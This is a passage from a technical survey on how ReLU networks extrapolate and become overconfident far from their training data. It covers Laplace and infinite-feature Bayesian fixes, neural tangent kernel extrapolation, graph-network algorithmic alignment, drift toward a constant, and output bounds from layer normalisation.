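The formula shrinks the mean logit by a factor that depends on the logit's variance. It never changes the sign, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same.

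With m = α and v = α², z tends to √(8/π), about 1.60, and the confidence tends to 83%. The exact limit, found above, is 84%.

### The Laplace approximation

The theorems of Kristiadi and colleagues hold for any Gaussian distribution over the weights. In their experiments they use the Laplace approximation, which needs no retraining. The mean μ is the trained weight vector. The covariance comes from the curvature of the training loss at μ. If H is the matrix of second derivatives of the cross-entropy, summed over the training data, then

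Σ = (H + I/σ₀²)⁻¹,

where σ₀² is the variance of the weights before any data arrive. In a direction with curvature λ, the variance is σ₀²/(1 + σ₀²λ). This is close to zero where moving the weights would quickly spoil the fit, and equal to σ₀² where moving them has no effect on the fit.

A network's output is not a linear function of all its weights, so Gaussian weights do not give a Gaussian logit. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore approximate the network near μ by a function that is linear in the weights. Under this approximation, the logit is Gaussian with mean f(x), computed with the trained weights, and variance dᵀΣd, where d is the gradient of the logit with respect to the weights at μ.

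### Why the confidence levels off

By the ray lemma, αx eventually stays in one outer region, where the logit is αu·x + c. Both u and c depend on the weights. A small change in the weights therefore changes the logit by an amount that also grows in proportion to α, and the variance grows like α². Numerator and denominator of z then grow at the same rate, so z converges. Theorem 2.3 bounds the limit of the confidence by

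σ( ‖u‖ / (s_min(J) √((π/8) λ_min(Σ))) ).

Here J contains the derivatives of u with respect to the weights, s_min(J) is its smallest singular value, and λ_min(Σ) is the smallest variance in any direction of weight space. The bound is informative only if s_min(J) is positive, which fails, for example, in a region where every hidden unit is off, because J is zero there.

Theorem 2.4 shows that it is enough to treat the last layer as random. If φ(x) is the list of values in the last hidden layer and the logit is w·φ(x), the limit is at most

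σ( ‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ_min(Σ)) ),

with μ and Σ now referring to the last layer only. This works because the mean μ·φ is at most ‖μ‖‖φ‖, while the variance φᵀΣφ is at least λ_min(Σ)‖φ‖².

These two inequalities hold for every φ, so the last-layer bound applies at every input, not only in the limit. The bound doesn't depend on ReLUs either, so it would also hold for features from a transformer. The piecewise affine form adds only that confidence converges along each ray instead of fluctuating below the bound.

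The two-unit network shows how much the limit can vary. Its second logit minus its first is h₁ − 2h₂ + 1. We give the weights 1 and −2 independent Gaussian distributions, each with variance 0.1, and keep the constant fixed.

| Direction | Mean gap at large α | Variance at large α | Limiting confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | α | about α² | 83% |
| (1, −1) | 1 − 4α | 0.4α² | 99.996% |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 73% |

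The first row repeats the calculation with mean α and variance α². In the second row, only h₂ is active, and its weight of −2 is more than six standard deviations from zero, so almost no draw changes the prediction. The bound in Theorem 2.4 is 99.999% for this row. A limit below 100% is therefore a weak guarantee unless the variance is large compared with the weights. For the single weight w from the start of the section, cutting the variance from 1 to 0.1 raises the limit from 83% to 99.4%.

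Increasing σ₀² raises the variance. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the confidence falls as σ₀² rises and approaches the ordinary network's confidence as σ₀² goes to zero. But a large σ₀² also lowers the confidence on ordinary inputs, and even an infinite σ₀² cannot widen the distribution in directions that the data determine well.

Their proof covers two classes and uses the probit formula, and they write that extending it to more classes is not straightforward. The qualitative conclusion still holds for K classes if the last layer's weights have a Gaussian distribution that allows variation in every direction. If the features grow along a ray, then for almost every draw of the weights, the probability of the class with the steepest logit tends to 1. Each class has the steepest logit in a positive share of the draws, so the average confidence tends to the largest of these shares, which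 is below 1. This argument uses no approximation, but it gives no simple bound like the one for two classes.

### Experiments with the Laplace approximation

For their two-class tests, Kristiadi and colleagues used the two classes in each dataset that a classifier most often confuses. They ran the networks on 2,000 noise images multiplied by 100. The ordinary networks' average confidence on this noise was between 98.8% and 100%. A last-layer Laplace approximation reduced this to 67.5% for MNIST and to between 50.6% and 53.5% for the other three datasets, close to the ideal of 50%.

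Confidence on real test images also fell, from 99.9% to 79.4% for MNIST and from 96.3% to 76.4% for CIFAR-10. The probit formula does not change the predicted classes, so a drop this large can make a classifier underconfident on the inputs it was built for.

With all classes, they multiplied the noise by 2,000 and also tried two approximations that cover every layer. The diagonal version ignores correlations between weights, and the Kronecker-factored version keeps some of the correlations within each layer. The table gives the average confidence on the scaled noise.

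| Trained on | Ordinary | Last layer | All layers, diagonal | All layers, Kronecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 99.9% | 84.9% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 60.7% | 61.8% |
| SVHN | 98.7% | 27.5% | 60.8% | 62.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 5.9% | 41.5% | 37.1% |

The last-layer method has the best result on three datasets but fails on MNIST, where it is more confident about the noise than about real digits (98.4%). Kristiadi and colleagues write that all the Bayesian methods perform well in this test, which is hard to reconcile with the MNIST result. That result does not contradict the theorem, which covers only two classes and would allow a limit of 99.9% even in that case.

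The test also somewhat favours the method, because σ₀² was chosen to give high confidence on validation images and low confidence on uniform noise, and the distant inputs are the same kind of noise at a larger scale.

The gain is smaller on real images from other datasets. For the CIFAR-10 network, average confidence on images of house numbers fell from 62.5% to 45.9%. But AUROC, the chance that a CIFAR-10 image receives higher confidence than an image of a house number, rose only from 95.8% to 96.4%.

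The last-layer method is fast because only the last layer has to be evaluated repeatedly. Classifying the CIFAR-10 test set took 1.7 seconds with this method, 1.2 with the ordinary network and 151 with the Kronecker-factored version.

### Infinitely many ReLU features

The confidence falls to 1/K for K classes only if the variance grows faster than α². A Gaussian over finitely many ReLU features cannot produce this growth, because the units eventually stop switching on or off along every ray. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2021) therefore adds a random function built from infinitely many ReLUs, with kinks at every distance from the origin.

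The construction starts with one input x. Place K features max(0, x − cᵢ) at equal spacing between 0 and some C, and give each an independent Gaussian weight with mean zero and variance σ²C/K. The variance of their weighted sum at x is

σ²(C/K) Σᵢ max(0, x − cᵢ)².

As K grows, the sum becomes an integral. For x up to C, it is

σ² ∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = σ²x³/3.

C no longer appears, so we can let it go to infinity and get cubic growth everywhere. If C stays finite, the variance grows only quadratically beyond C, even with infinitely many features. For σ² = 3 and C = 1, the variance beyond x = 1 is 3x² − 3x + 1. At x = 100 this is 29,701, compared with 1,000,000 when C is infinite.

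The variance of the random function grows cubically because its slope follows a random walk. At x, the slope is the sum of the weights of all features with kinks below x, so its variance is proportional to x. Multiplying the slope by a distance x multiplies that variance by x², which gives growth proportional to x³. The slope never becomes constant, so the function has no outer region and the ray lemma does not apply.

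A mirrored set of features covers negative x. When the input has several coordinates, Kristiadi and colleagues average the one-dimensional variances over them, so one large coordinate is enough to create uncertainty. They chose not to multiply the variances because the product would be zero whenever one coordinate is zero. Multiplying the input by α multiplies the averaged variance k(x) by α³.

Because the added function has mean zero, the mean logit still grows like α, but √(1 + (π/8)v) now grows like α^1.5. Their ratio, the scaled logit, falls like 1/√α, so the differences between the scaled logits also shrink to zero. By Theorem 4, every class probability therefore tends to 1/K, for any number of classes K. The proof linearises the network and uses a version of the probit formula that divides each logit by its own value of √(1 + (π/8)v) before applying softmax.

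The table compares the growth rates for two classes and a mean logit of α.

| α | Variance 0 | Variance α² | Variance α² + 0.001α³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| 100 | 100% | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 83.1% | 61.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 83.1% | 51.3% |

The cubic term eventually dominates, but it has little effect at first, and the approach to 50% is slow. The theorem holds whatever the size of σ², but the distance at which it becomes useful depends on σ².

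### Adding it to a trained network

The cubic form lets us skip fitting the added function to the training data, which would take a lot of computation for large datasets. Near the origin the function is almost zero, with a variance of only σ²/3000 at x = 0.1. If we centre and scale the inputs to lie there, the training data contain almost no information about the function, so its posterior is nearly the same as its prior. We can then leave the trained network's weights alone and add k(x) to the variance of each logit.

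One step in the derivation by Kristiadi and colleagues is weaker than they suggest. The full formula for the variance also subtracts a term for the information the data provide about the network's own output. They argue that this term is negligible because a trained network has little variance at the training points, but their upper bound for the term is never smaller than the network's whole variance multiplied by the number of training points, so the bound cannot show that the term is negligible. A better reason for dropping the term is that the Gaussian over the weights already incorporates the data, so subtracting the term would count the data twice. The limit of 1/K holds whether or not the term is dropped, because the term grows at most like α².

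In practice, making a prediction means drawing several networks from the Gaussian, adding noise with variance k(x) to each network's logits, and averaging the softmax outputs. Adding the noise requires one more pass through the trained network and a few evaluations of k.

The method has little effect close to the data when it is applied only to the inputs. An unfamiliar image can look ordinary pixel by pixel and still produce unusual hidden values, so Kristiadi and colleagues also apply the same construction to every hidden layer. Each layer has its own σ², which they tune on validation images, with or without additional noise images.

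### How well the extension works

The extension lowered the average confidence of three Bayesian methods on noise multiplied by 2,000. Two of these methods are SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that training passes through, and deep kernel learning, which replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions.

| Method | CIFAR-10, before / after | SVHN, before / after |
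|---|---|---|
| Kronecker-factored Laplace | 64.5% / 29.9% | 63.4% / 27.5% |
| SWAG | 63.5% / 29.3% | 50.2% / 27.5% |
| Deep kernel learning | 46.4% / 22.0% | 49.1% / 22.1% |

All of these values are well above the ideal of 10%, probably in large part because only ten draws were averaged. When the noise in the logits is large, each draw assigns nearly all its probability to a random class. Ten such draws rarely spread evenly over ten classes, and the most frequent class receives 27.5% of them on average, which is the value for two of the three methods on SVHN. With more draws, the confidence should fall further.

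Kristiadi and colleagues set each classifier's confidence threshold so that it accepted 95% of ordinary test images, then measured how many unfamiliar images of normal brightness it accepted. The table shows averages over five unfamiliar datasets. The last column is for the extension tuned with extra noise images.

| Trained on | Ordinary | Last-layer Laplace | With extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28.2% | 24.8% | 3.6% |
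| CIFAR-10 | 38.9% | 29.8% | 24.2% |
| SVHN | 17.8% | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.2% | 69.5% | 63.0% |

The large improvement on MNIST comes mostly from images that look nothing like digits. On handwritten letters, the acceptance rate fell only from 23.3% to 21.7%.

Accuracy changed by at most 0.3 percentage points, but the expected calibration error, which measures the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 2.8% to 12.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 4.7% to 15.8% on CIFAR-100. Tuning without noise images kept the calibration error at 3.6% and 5.7%, but made the gains in the table smaller. Kristiadi and colleagues attribute this trade-off to unfamiliar inputs that lie close to the training data, because one σ² per layer cannot give those inputs a high variance and the training data a low one.

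### A proof that uncertainty stops changing

In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà reach a conclusion that seems to contradict these results. They consider K ReLU classifiers, which may be the members of an ensemble (networks trained separately) or draws from a distribution over weights. They increase one input feature without limit and hold the others fixed. If the matrix V of the outer region that each network reaches has no zero entries, their Theorem 1 states that four measures of uncertainty settle at fixed values:

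- the confidence of the averaged prediction
- the variance of the class probabilities between networks, averaged over the classes
- the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is largest when all classes are equally likely
- the mutual information, which is that entropy minus the average entropy of the single networks.

They conclude that such models cannot reliably identify out-of-distribution inputs.

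The proof follows a straight line until the input lies in an outer region of every network. There, each network typically becomes certain of one class, so all four measures depend only on how the networks vote. With ten networks and two classes, the possible values include the following, with entropies in nats.

| Votes | Confidence | Class variance | Entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
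| 10 to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 to 2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 to 5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Ulmer and Cinà derive their theorem by showing that the gradient of the class probabilities with respect to the input vanishes far away. The assumption that V has no zero entries does not guarantee this. For the logits x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, V has no zero entries, but the probabilities depend only on x₂, so their gradient stays the same however large x₁ becomes. The gradient does vanish if the logits have different slopes in the direction of travel, which Ulmer and Cinà assume elsewhere in the paper. The statement about fixed levels holds without either condition, because each logit is affine on the last part of the line and the softmax of affine functions always converges.

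Their experiments use 500 training points from the half-moons dataset, two interlocking crescents in the plane. They trained a single network, an ensemble, an "anchored" ensemble whose training encourages its members to differ, and a network with dropout left on at test time. They plotted each measure of uncertainty and its gradient. For most combinations of model and measure, uncertainty was constant over large, open-ended areas away from the data. These areas were least noticeable for the anchored ensemble, whose members disagreed most. Bayes by backprop, another variational method, is missing from the results because they found no settings that trained it well.

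The two sets of results are compatible. Ulmer and Cinà prove that the uncertainty stops changing, while Kristiadi and colleagues prove that, for a Gaussian over the weights, confidence levels off below 100%. Both results hold for the weight w with mean 1 and variance 1, where confidence settles at 84%. Confidence also settles in the infinite-feature extension, at 1/K, although the extension's random functions are not ReLU networks and so fall outside Theorem 1.

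Whether a detector works depends on how the confidence level far from the data compares with the confidence on familiar inputs, and Theorem 1 does not determine this. With last-layer Laplace on CIFAR-10, confidence was 17.4% on distant noise and 92.8% on real test images, and it separated the two perfectly. On MNIST, the figures were 99.9% and 98.4%, so the noise looked more familiar than the digits. Ulmer and Cinà leave open how the level depends on the diversity of the networks, and they list adding Bayesian capabilities to the architecture among the possible remedies.

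### Periodic activations

The periodic activations of Meronen, Trapp and Solin offer another repair. They keep both the mean and the variance bounded, so neither has to outgrow the other. Take the features sin(ωx) and cos(ωx) with independent weights of variance s². Before training, the output has variance

s²(sin²(ωx) + cos²(ωx)) = s²

at every x, so no input is more uncertain than another. Training then reduces the variance near the data.

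With a single frequency ω, the output repeats with period 2π/ω, so the confident region around the data reappears at regular intervals, even where there are no data. Using many different frequencies prevents the copies from lining up. In the limit of infinitely many frequencies drawn from a continuous distribution, the outputs at two points become uncorrelated as the distance between them grows. The training data then have no influence on distant predictions, and the confidence returns to 1/K if the mean before training was zero. A network with finitely many frequencies only approximates this, because far enough away all its waves come arbitrarily close to lining up again, though with many frequencies that distance is usually very large.

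## ReLU regression and graph networks outside the training range

A regression network, which predicts a number such as a distance or a velocity, has no softmax to bound its output, so its errors can grow without limit. By the ray lemma, its output eventually follows a straight line along every ray, but the lemma doesn't determine the line's slope or where the last bend is.

Suppose a ReLU network g fits its training data on the interval from −1 to 1. The network

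g(t) + c·max(0, t − 2)

has the same training error for every c, but its slope beyond t = 2 differs by c. Moving the kink from 2 to 2,000 postpones the last bend. The choice between these functions depends on training, not on architecture. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, make this point about their own results, which they derive from gradient descent instead of from the number of regions.

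### The neural tangent kernel

A step of gradient descent on the error at a training point xᵢ moves the weights along the gradient of f(xᵢ). This also changes the output at any other input x, in proportion to

K(x, xᵢ) = ∇f(x)·∇f(xᵢ),

where both gradients are with respect to the weights. K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). A large value means that fitting the network at xᵢ strongly affects its prediction at x.

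In an ordinary network, K changes as the weights move. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed in 2018 that in a very wide network with suitably scaled random weights, K stays almost constant, because each weight needs to move only slightly. The network then behaves like an affine function of its weights, a regime that *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) links to the term "lazy training". If the steps are very small and training continues until the error is zero, the result is a kernel regression,

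f(x) = c₁K(x, x₁) + … + cₙK(x, xₙ),

whose coefficients make f pass through every training point. This leaves out the network's output before training, which is zero on average over random initialisations.

With one hidden layer of ReLUs, the kernel has a closed form. If φ is the angle between x and x′, then up to a constant factor

K(x, x′) = ‖x‖‖x′‖ (2(π − φ) cos φ + sin φ) / (2π).

To include biases, Xu and colleagues append the number 1 to every input. A network with one input t and a single training point, the value 1 at t = 0, then becomes

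f(t) = 1 + |t|/(2π) − arctan(|t|)/π.

This function equals 0.91 at t = 1, 2.1 at t = 10 and 16.4 at t = 100, although the only value in the training data is 1. For positive t it approaches the line ½ + t/(2π). It lies above that line by arctan(1/t)/π, which is 0.25 at t = 1 and 0.03 at t = 10. The function never becomes exactly straight. An infinitely wide network has kinks at every distance, so the ray lemma doesn't apply to it.

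Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues states that this happens along every ray, for any training set. They call the network "two-layer" because they count weight matrices, but it has one hidden layer. For a direction v and any h > 0, the slope

(f((t + h)v) − f(tv))/h

tends to a constant β_v as t grows, and a distance t proportional to 1/ε is enough to bring it within ε of β_v.

The proof is based on how the hidden units behave along the ray tv as t grows. A unit with weights w and bias b is active at tv if w·v + b/t is positive, so the bias matters less as t grows. If v has length 1 and the biases have the same random distribution as the weights, the share of units that switch on or off beyond t is arctan(1/t)/π, or about 3% at t = 10.

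The factor in front of 1/ε depends on the training data and the direction, and the theorem doesn't give its value, so it provides a rate but not a distance. Xu and colleagues say the result describes the network close to its training data, but the support for that claim comes from their experiments.

### How soon the line begins

Xu and colleagues trained ordinary finite networks on simple nonlinear functions, in more than 2,000 combinations of dataset, architecture and training settings. For each network, they picked 5,000 random directions and found where each one left the training range. Along each direction, they recorded about 100 predictions beyond that point, at distances of up to ten times the size of the training range, and fitted a straight line to them. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect line. They report an R² above 0.99 in every case in the main text, but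 in more than 96% of cases in the appendix.

This threshold is less strict than it looks. If the training range has radius 1, the test covers distances from 1 to 11, where a straight line fits even the parabola t² with an R² of about 0.96, and √t with about 0.98. The experiment shows that the predictions are straighter than the functions the networks were meant to learn, but a moderate bend just outside the data would hardly lower R².

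Ziomek and colleagues saw the same behaviour in one-input networks trained on a sinusoid, a line and a parabola. A plain ReLU network typically continued the local trend at the edge of its data. For the parabola t² with training data from −1 to 1, the continuation past t = 1 is 2t − 1. It gives 3 instead of 4 at t = 2, an error of 25%, and 19 instead of 100 at t = 10, an error of 81%.

A ReLU network can therefore extrapolate only targets that are almost linear along rays. Xu and colleagues tested this with up to eight inputs, training on values up to 0.5 or 1 and testing on values up to 2, 5 or 10. The networks failed on quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots. With suitable settings, they succeeded on the L1 norm, |x₁| + … + |x_d|. This function is exactly linear along each ray from the origin, and its kinks all pass through the origin, where there are training data.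 The result depended on the settings, and some networks failed on the L1 norm even with one input.

Other activations let networks extrapolate a wider range of functions, but they also have limits. With the activation t², networks with one hidden layer extrapolated quadratic functions, but networks with three hidden layers did not, because the polynomial degree doubles with each layer and can reach 8. The survey *Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025) reports a related theorem that networks that multiply features together can extrapolate to nonlinear functions in the NTK regime, with or without ReLUs. Such products take a network out of the CPWA class, so the straight-line limit no longer holds.

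### When a linear target is recovered

A ReLU network can fail to extrapolate even a linear target. For example, consider a network with one input and no biases, trained on a single point of the target 3t, the value 3 at t = 1. The kernel between t = 1 and any negative input is zero, since the angle between them is π, so the trained network is 3·max(0, t). It matches the target for positive inputs but returns 0 for all negative ones.

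Adding the opposite point fixes this. Lemma 1 of Xu and colleagues covers d inputs and a training set that contains d perpendicular vectors together with their negatives, 2d points in all. If the labels come from a linear function β·x, the infinitely wide network equals β·x at every input, however far away. Their proof solves a constrained optimisation problem, but the closed form of the kernel gives a shorter one. Replacing x′ by −x′ changes the angle from φ to π − φ, and subtracting the two kernels leaves

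K(x, x′) − K(x, −x′) = x·x′.

The curved parts cancel exactly, so kernel regression can build any linear function from the kernels at the 2d points. No other combination of these kernels has the same values at those points.

Both proofs require a network without biases. Once we append a 1 to each input, the vectors for x′ and −x′ are no longer opposite, and the cancellation fails. For the target t and the training points −1 and 1, the kernel with biases gives about 6.4 at t = 10, and its slope tends to 0.59 instead of 1. Theorem 1 is trivial without biases, because the output is then exactly proportional to t along every ray, so it is informative only for networks that the lemma does not cover.

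Xu and colleagues checked the lemma by running the kernel regression on 100 training sets of 2d points, and the test error was zero up to rounding. They add that reproducing this result requires a specific implementation of the kernel, because others use different settings.

Their Theorem 2 replaces the 2d special points with a more practical condition. If the training distribution covers a connected set that meets every ray from the origin, such as a cube around it, the network converges to the linear target as the number of training points grows. In experiments with 1, 2 and 32 inputs, ordinary networks extrapolated linear targets well when the data covered all directions. Errors were much larger when Xu and colleagues fixed one coordinate at 0.1 or restricted some coordinates to positive values. They suggest that spurious correlations cause the same problem. For example, if every camel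 in a photo collection stands in a desert, the data lack the directions in which the animal and the background vary separately.

### Graph networks that need only linear steps

Some graph networks extrapolate well on highly nonlinear tasks, such as finding shortest paths in graphs larger than any in the training set. In each layer, a small ReLU network processes every pair of neighbouring nodes, and each node then combines the results from its neighbours, usually by adding them.

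The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds shortest paths in a similar way. If d(v) is the current distance from the source to node v, and w(v, u) is the length of the edge from v to u, it repeatedly sets

d(u) = min over neighbours v of d(v) + w(v, u).

If a node has neighbours at distances 3 and 7, connected by edges of length 6 and 1, its new distance is min(9, 8) = 8. If the network takes the minimum over neighbours, its modules only have to compute d(v) + w(v, u), a linear step that a ReLU module can extrapolate. If the network sums over neighbours instead, the modules have to approximate the minimum, and the approximation can fail outside the training range.

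More than one set of weights can perform the addition exactly. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (2025) analyses a small network that multiplies d(v) + w(v, u) by a, adds b, applies a ReLU, takes the minimum over neighbours, multiplies by a positive number p, adds q and applies another ReLU. The result is exactly the Bellman–Ford step if pa = 1, pb + q = 0 and the first ReLU's input is never negative. With a = ½, b = 3, p = 2 and q = −6, the two candidates 9 and 8 become 7.5 and 7, and the smaller one gives 2·7 − 6 = 8. The same weights are correct for edges of any length.

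Xu and colleagues generalise this into the hypothesis that a network can extrapolate if its architecture or input already contains the nonlinear steps of the task, so that its modules only have to learn the linear ones. They call this linear algorithmic alignment and tested it on three tasks.

| Task | Training range | Test range | Nonlinear step supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum degree | 20–30 nodes | 50–100 nodes | Maximum over all nodes |
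| Shortest path | 20–40 nodes, edge lengths 1–5 | 50–70 nodes, edge lengths 1–10 | Minimum over neighbours |
| n-body, new masses | Central mass 100 kg, others 0.02–9 kg | Central mass 200 kg, others 0.04–18 kg | Force term as an input |
| n-body, new distances | At least 30 m apart | 1–20 m apart | Force term as an input |

In every row, supplying the nonlinear step greatly reduced the error in the test range and made less difference within the training range.

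The first task is to find the largest degree in a graph, where a node's degree is its number of neighbours. A maximum is piecewise linear, so Xu and colleagues are incorrect when they argue that networks with sums fail here because a maximum is not a composition of piecewise linear functions. The sum network in their test fails for a simpler reason. When all nodes start with the same number, every module returns the same vector c, so a node of degree k receives kc. Adding up all nodes gives 2Ec, where E is the number of edges. A star and a path with four nodes each have maximum degrees of 3 and 2, but both have three edges, so the network gives them the same answer whatever its weights, even inside the training range.

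For the version with a maximum over nodes, Xu and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide network learns the task exactly if the training graphs are varied enough. Each graph has a vector made up of its largest degree, its smallest degree, and each of these multiplied by the number of nodes with that degree. The graphs are varied enough if these vectors span four dimensions. The smallest degree matters because a unit with a negative weight turns the maximum into a minimum. Paths alone are not enough, because a path with n nodes has the vector (2, 1, 2(n − 2), 2), in which only one entry varies.

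In the experiments, training on cycles, ladders or graphs in which every node has degree 4 gave larger errors, which is consistent with the theorem. Training on complete graphs, in which every node is connected to every other, worked well. Xu and colleagues count this as support for the theorem, but complete graphs don't meet its condition, because every node has both the largest and the smallest degree and the lists therefore span only two dimensions. So the condition, though sufficient in theory, appears to be unnecessary in practice. For shortest paths, the error was high when the training graphs were very sparse or very dense, and lower in between.

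The n-body task is to predict the velocities of three stars a moment later. The pull of star v on star u is proportional to

m_v (x_v − x_u)/‖x_v − x_u‖³,

where m_v is the mass of v and the x's are positions. At a third of the distance the pull is nine times as strong, and a module that has learned an approximation for distances above 30 m does not continue this curve. When the network received the expression above as an input for each pair of stars, it only had to add up these terms and extrapolated much better. Xu and colleagues note that the new input contains no extra information about the stars. It does contain most of the law of gravity, however, so what remains is close to an ordinary linear regression. They acknowledge that finding the right nonlinear step requires knowledge of the task or an extensive search.

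### Drift towards a constant

Networks for images and text often behave in nearly the opposite way. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) find that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions tend to approach a constant close to the "optimal constant solution", the best prediction a network could make without using the input. With squared error, this solution is the average training label, and with cross-entropy it is the frequency of each class in the training data.

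"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" tests convolutional networks and a small transformer on shifted data, using eight datasets and three loss functions. The shifts include added noise and blur, sketches instead of photographs, skin images from other countries, and product reviews by other customers. To measure a shift, the paper trains a simple classifier to tell shifted inputs from training inputs, then averages the probability it assigns to each shifted input being shifted. The score is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. Across datasets, architectures and losses, predictions moved closer to the constant that minimises average training loss as the score rose.

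The evidence from the reviews is weaker than the rest because Kang and colleagues kept only the misclassified shifted reviews, to amplify the shift. Networks are usually less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone would move the average prediction towards the class frequencies.

Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to the later layers, where the weight matrices respond mainly to a few directions that are common in the training data. Unfamiliar inputs produce hidden values that lie partly outside those directions, so multiplying by the weights shrinks them, and the shrinkage accumulates from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the biases. When they replaced the hidden values in a late layer with zeros, the output was indeed close to the optimal constant. They found similar patterns with batch normalisation, layer normalisation and neither.

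Predictions do not always drift toward the constant. Adversarial changes to MNIST digits increased the hidden values and moved the predictions away from it. Impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, had the same effect when added to photographs of faces in an age-prediction task. The network predicted higher ages, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input therefore moves the prediction away from the constant if it contains a pattern to which the weights respond strongly.

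### Do real shifts resemble rays?

Moving along a ray changes only the size of an input, whereas most of the shifts in Kang and colleagues' tests change its direction and leave its size about the same. For example, rotating a digit barely changes its total brightness, and a sketch has the same range of pixel values as a photograph. Their theory also applies only to inputs of length at most 1, so it doesn't cover rays.

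The two findings can hold for the same network. Suppose the output is 5 + s‖x‖, where 5 is the average label and the slope s depends on the direction of x. The slope is about 3 in familiar directions and 0.01 in an unfamiliar one. In that unfamiliar direction, an input of length 1 gives 5.01, almost exactly the average, but an input of length 1,000 gives 15. Kang and colleagues' result is about how small s tends to be in unfamiliar directions, and Xu and colleagues' is about growth along a fixed direction.

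Some of the shifts Xu and colleagues tested are closer to rays, such as doubling all the masses in the n-body task or the longest edges in a graph.

*Exactness at Inference* also concludes that both results are correct in their own settings, and offers three reasons for the drift: softmax outputs cannot diverge, normalisation layers bound the hidden values, and little more than the biases remains for distant inputs in high dimensions. Only the third fits the evidence, because softmax outputs usually approach certainty along a ray, not the class frequencies, and Kang and colleagues saw hidden values shrink even without normalisation.

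*Exactness at Inference* adds that drifting to a constant can be the more dangerous failure, because a plausible average is less suspicious than a huge number. The danger depends on the constant. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible answer, with +1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one class is 0.1 − 3.6 = −3.5, so a network that falls back on the averages abstains. On four datasets, this network abstained more often as the shift grew and received more reward than an ordinary classifier. The comparison favours it, because Kang and colleagues didn't let the ordinary classifier abstain when its confidence was below a threshold.

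## A ReLU network with one layer normalisation

The drift towards a constant depends on what a network has learned, and it has exceptions. Layer normalisation limits the network's output more predictably, because the layer's output has a maximum size that does not depend on the input. A single such layer in the right place can keep the whole network's output bounded.

### The bound for a finite network

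Suppose the layer normalises m numbers with variance σ². Let zᵢ be the i-th number after the layer subtracts the mean and divides by √(σ² + ε), but before it applies the learned scale γᵢ and shift βᵢ. The zᵢ sum to zero, and their squares sum to mσ²/(σ² + ε), which is at most m, so the vector z has length at most √m, however large the input is.

No single entry can reach √m, because the entries sum to zero. The other m − 1 entries sum to −zᵢ, so their squares sum to at least zᵢ²/(m − 1). Adding zᵢ² gives zᵢ²·m/(m − 1) ≤ m, so |zᵢ| ≤ √(m − 1). *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses this limit to bound a transformer's internal values when its input varies within a small neighbourhood. Doubling the number of layers does not loosen the bound on the normalisations' outputs, but the bound does not cover the values computed between them.

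Now suppose every path from the input to the output passes through the normalisation, and let g be the function that the later layers compute. If g is continuous, it is bounded on any closed ball, so the network's output is bounded over the whole input space. If g also has a Lipschitz constant M, then

‖f(x) − g(β)‖ ≤ M · max|γᵢ| · √m for every input x.

Boundedness does not require the later part of the network to be continuous. If that part uses step activations, it may jump between affine pieces, but there are finitely many pieces and each is bounded on a ball. The condition that every path passes through the normalisation is still needed, because a shortcut around it, as in x + W·LN(x), lets the output grow without limit.

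If the earlier layers are CPWA, the output also tends to a constant along every ray. By the ray lemma, those layers return αVx + a once α is large enough. Subtracting the mean leaves αp + q, where p and q are the centred versions of Vx and a. If p is not zero, z tends to √m·p/‖p‖. If p is zero, the centred input stays at q, so with ε > 0 the output is constant from then on.

We can insert such a layer into the two-unit network, between the hidden units and the logits, with γ = 1, β = 0 and ε = 10⁻⁵. It replaces (h₁, h₂) with (s, −s), where s depends only on h₁ − h₂ and lies between −1 and 1. If we leave the other weights unchanged, the logits become z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 3s + 1, so z₂ − z₁ stays between −2 and 4.

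| Direction | Predicted class | Limiting confidence, original | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | second | 100% | 98.2% |
| (1, −1) | first | 100% | 88.1% |
| (−1, 0) | second | 73% | 73% |

The output settles in every direction, but how far out this happens depends on the direction. Along (1, 0), h₁ − h₂ equals −1 for all α ≥ 1, and the network predicts the first class with 88% confidence. Along (1, 0.001), h₁ − h₂ is 0.002α − 1, which changes sign at α = 500. Until shortly before that point, the network predicts the first class with about 88% confidence, and soon after it predicts the second with about 98%. In directions closer to (1, 0), the change happens even further out. A change of region at large α can therefore reverse the prediction, whereas in a CPWA network it barely alters the slope.

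### The last normalisation in a transformer

Most language models meet the condition on paths at the end of the network. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) describes how a typical model finishes with a normalisation followed by a linear layer, which produces one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The normalisation places its output on a sphere, and the linear layer stretches and rotates that sphere into an ellipse. The logits therefore stay bounded whatever the earlier attention layers and residual connections do.

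Bounded logits keep the confidence below 1. If no logit can exceed another by more than G, a model with v tokens has a confidence of at most

1/(1 + (v − 1) exp(−G)).

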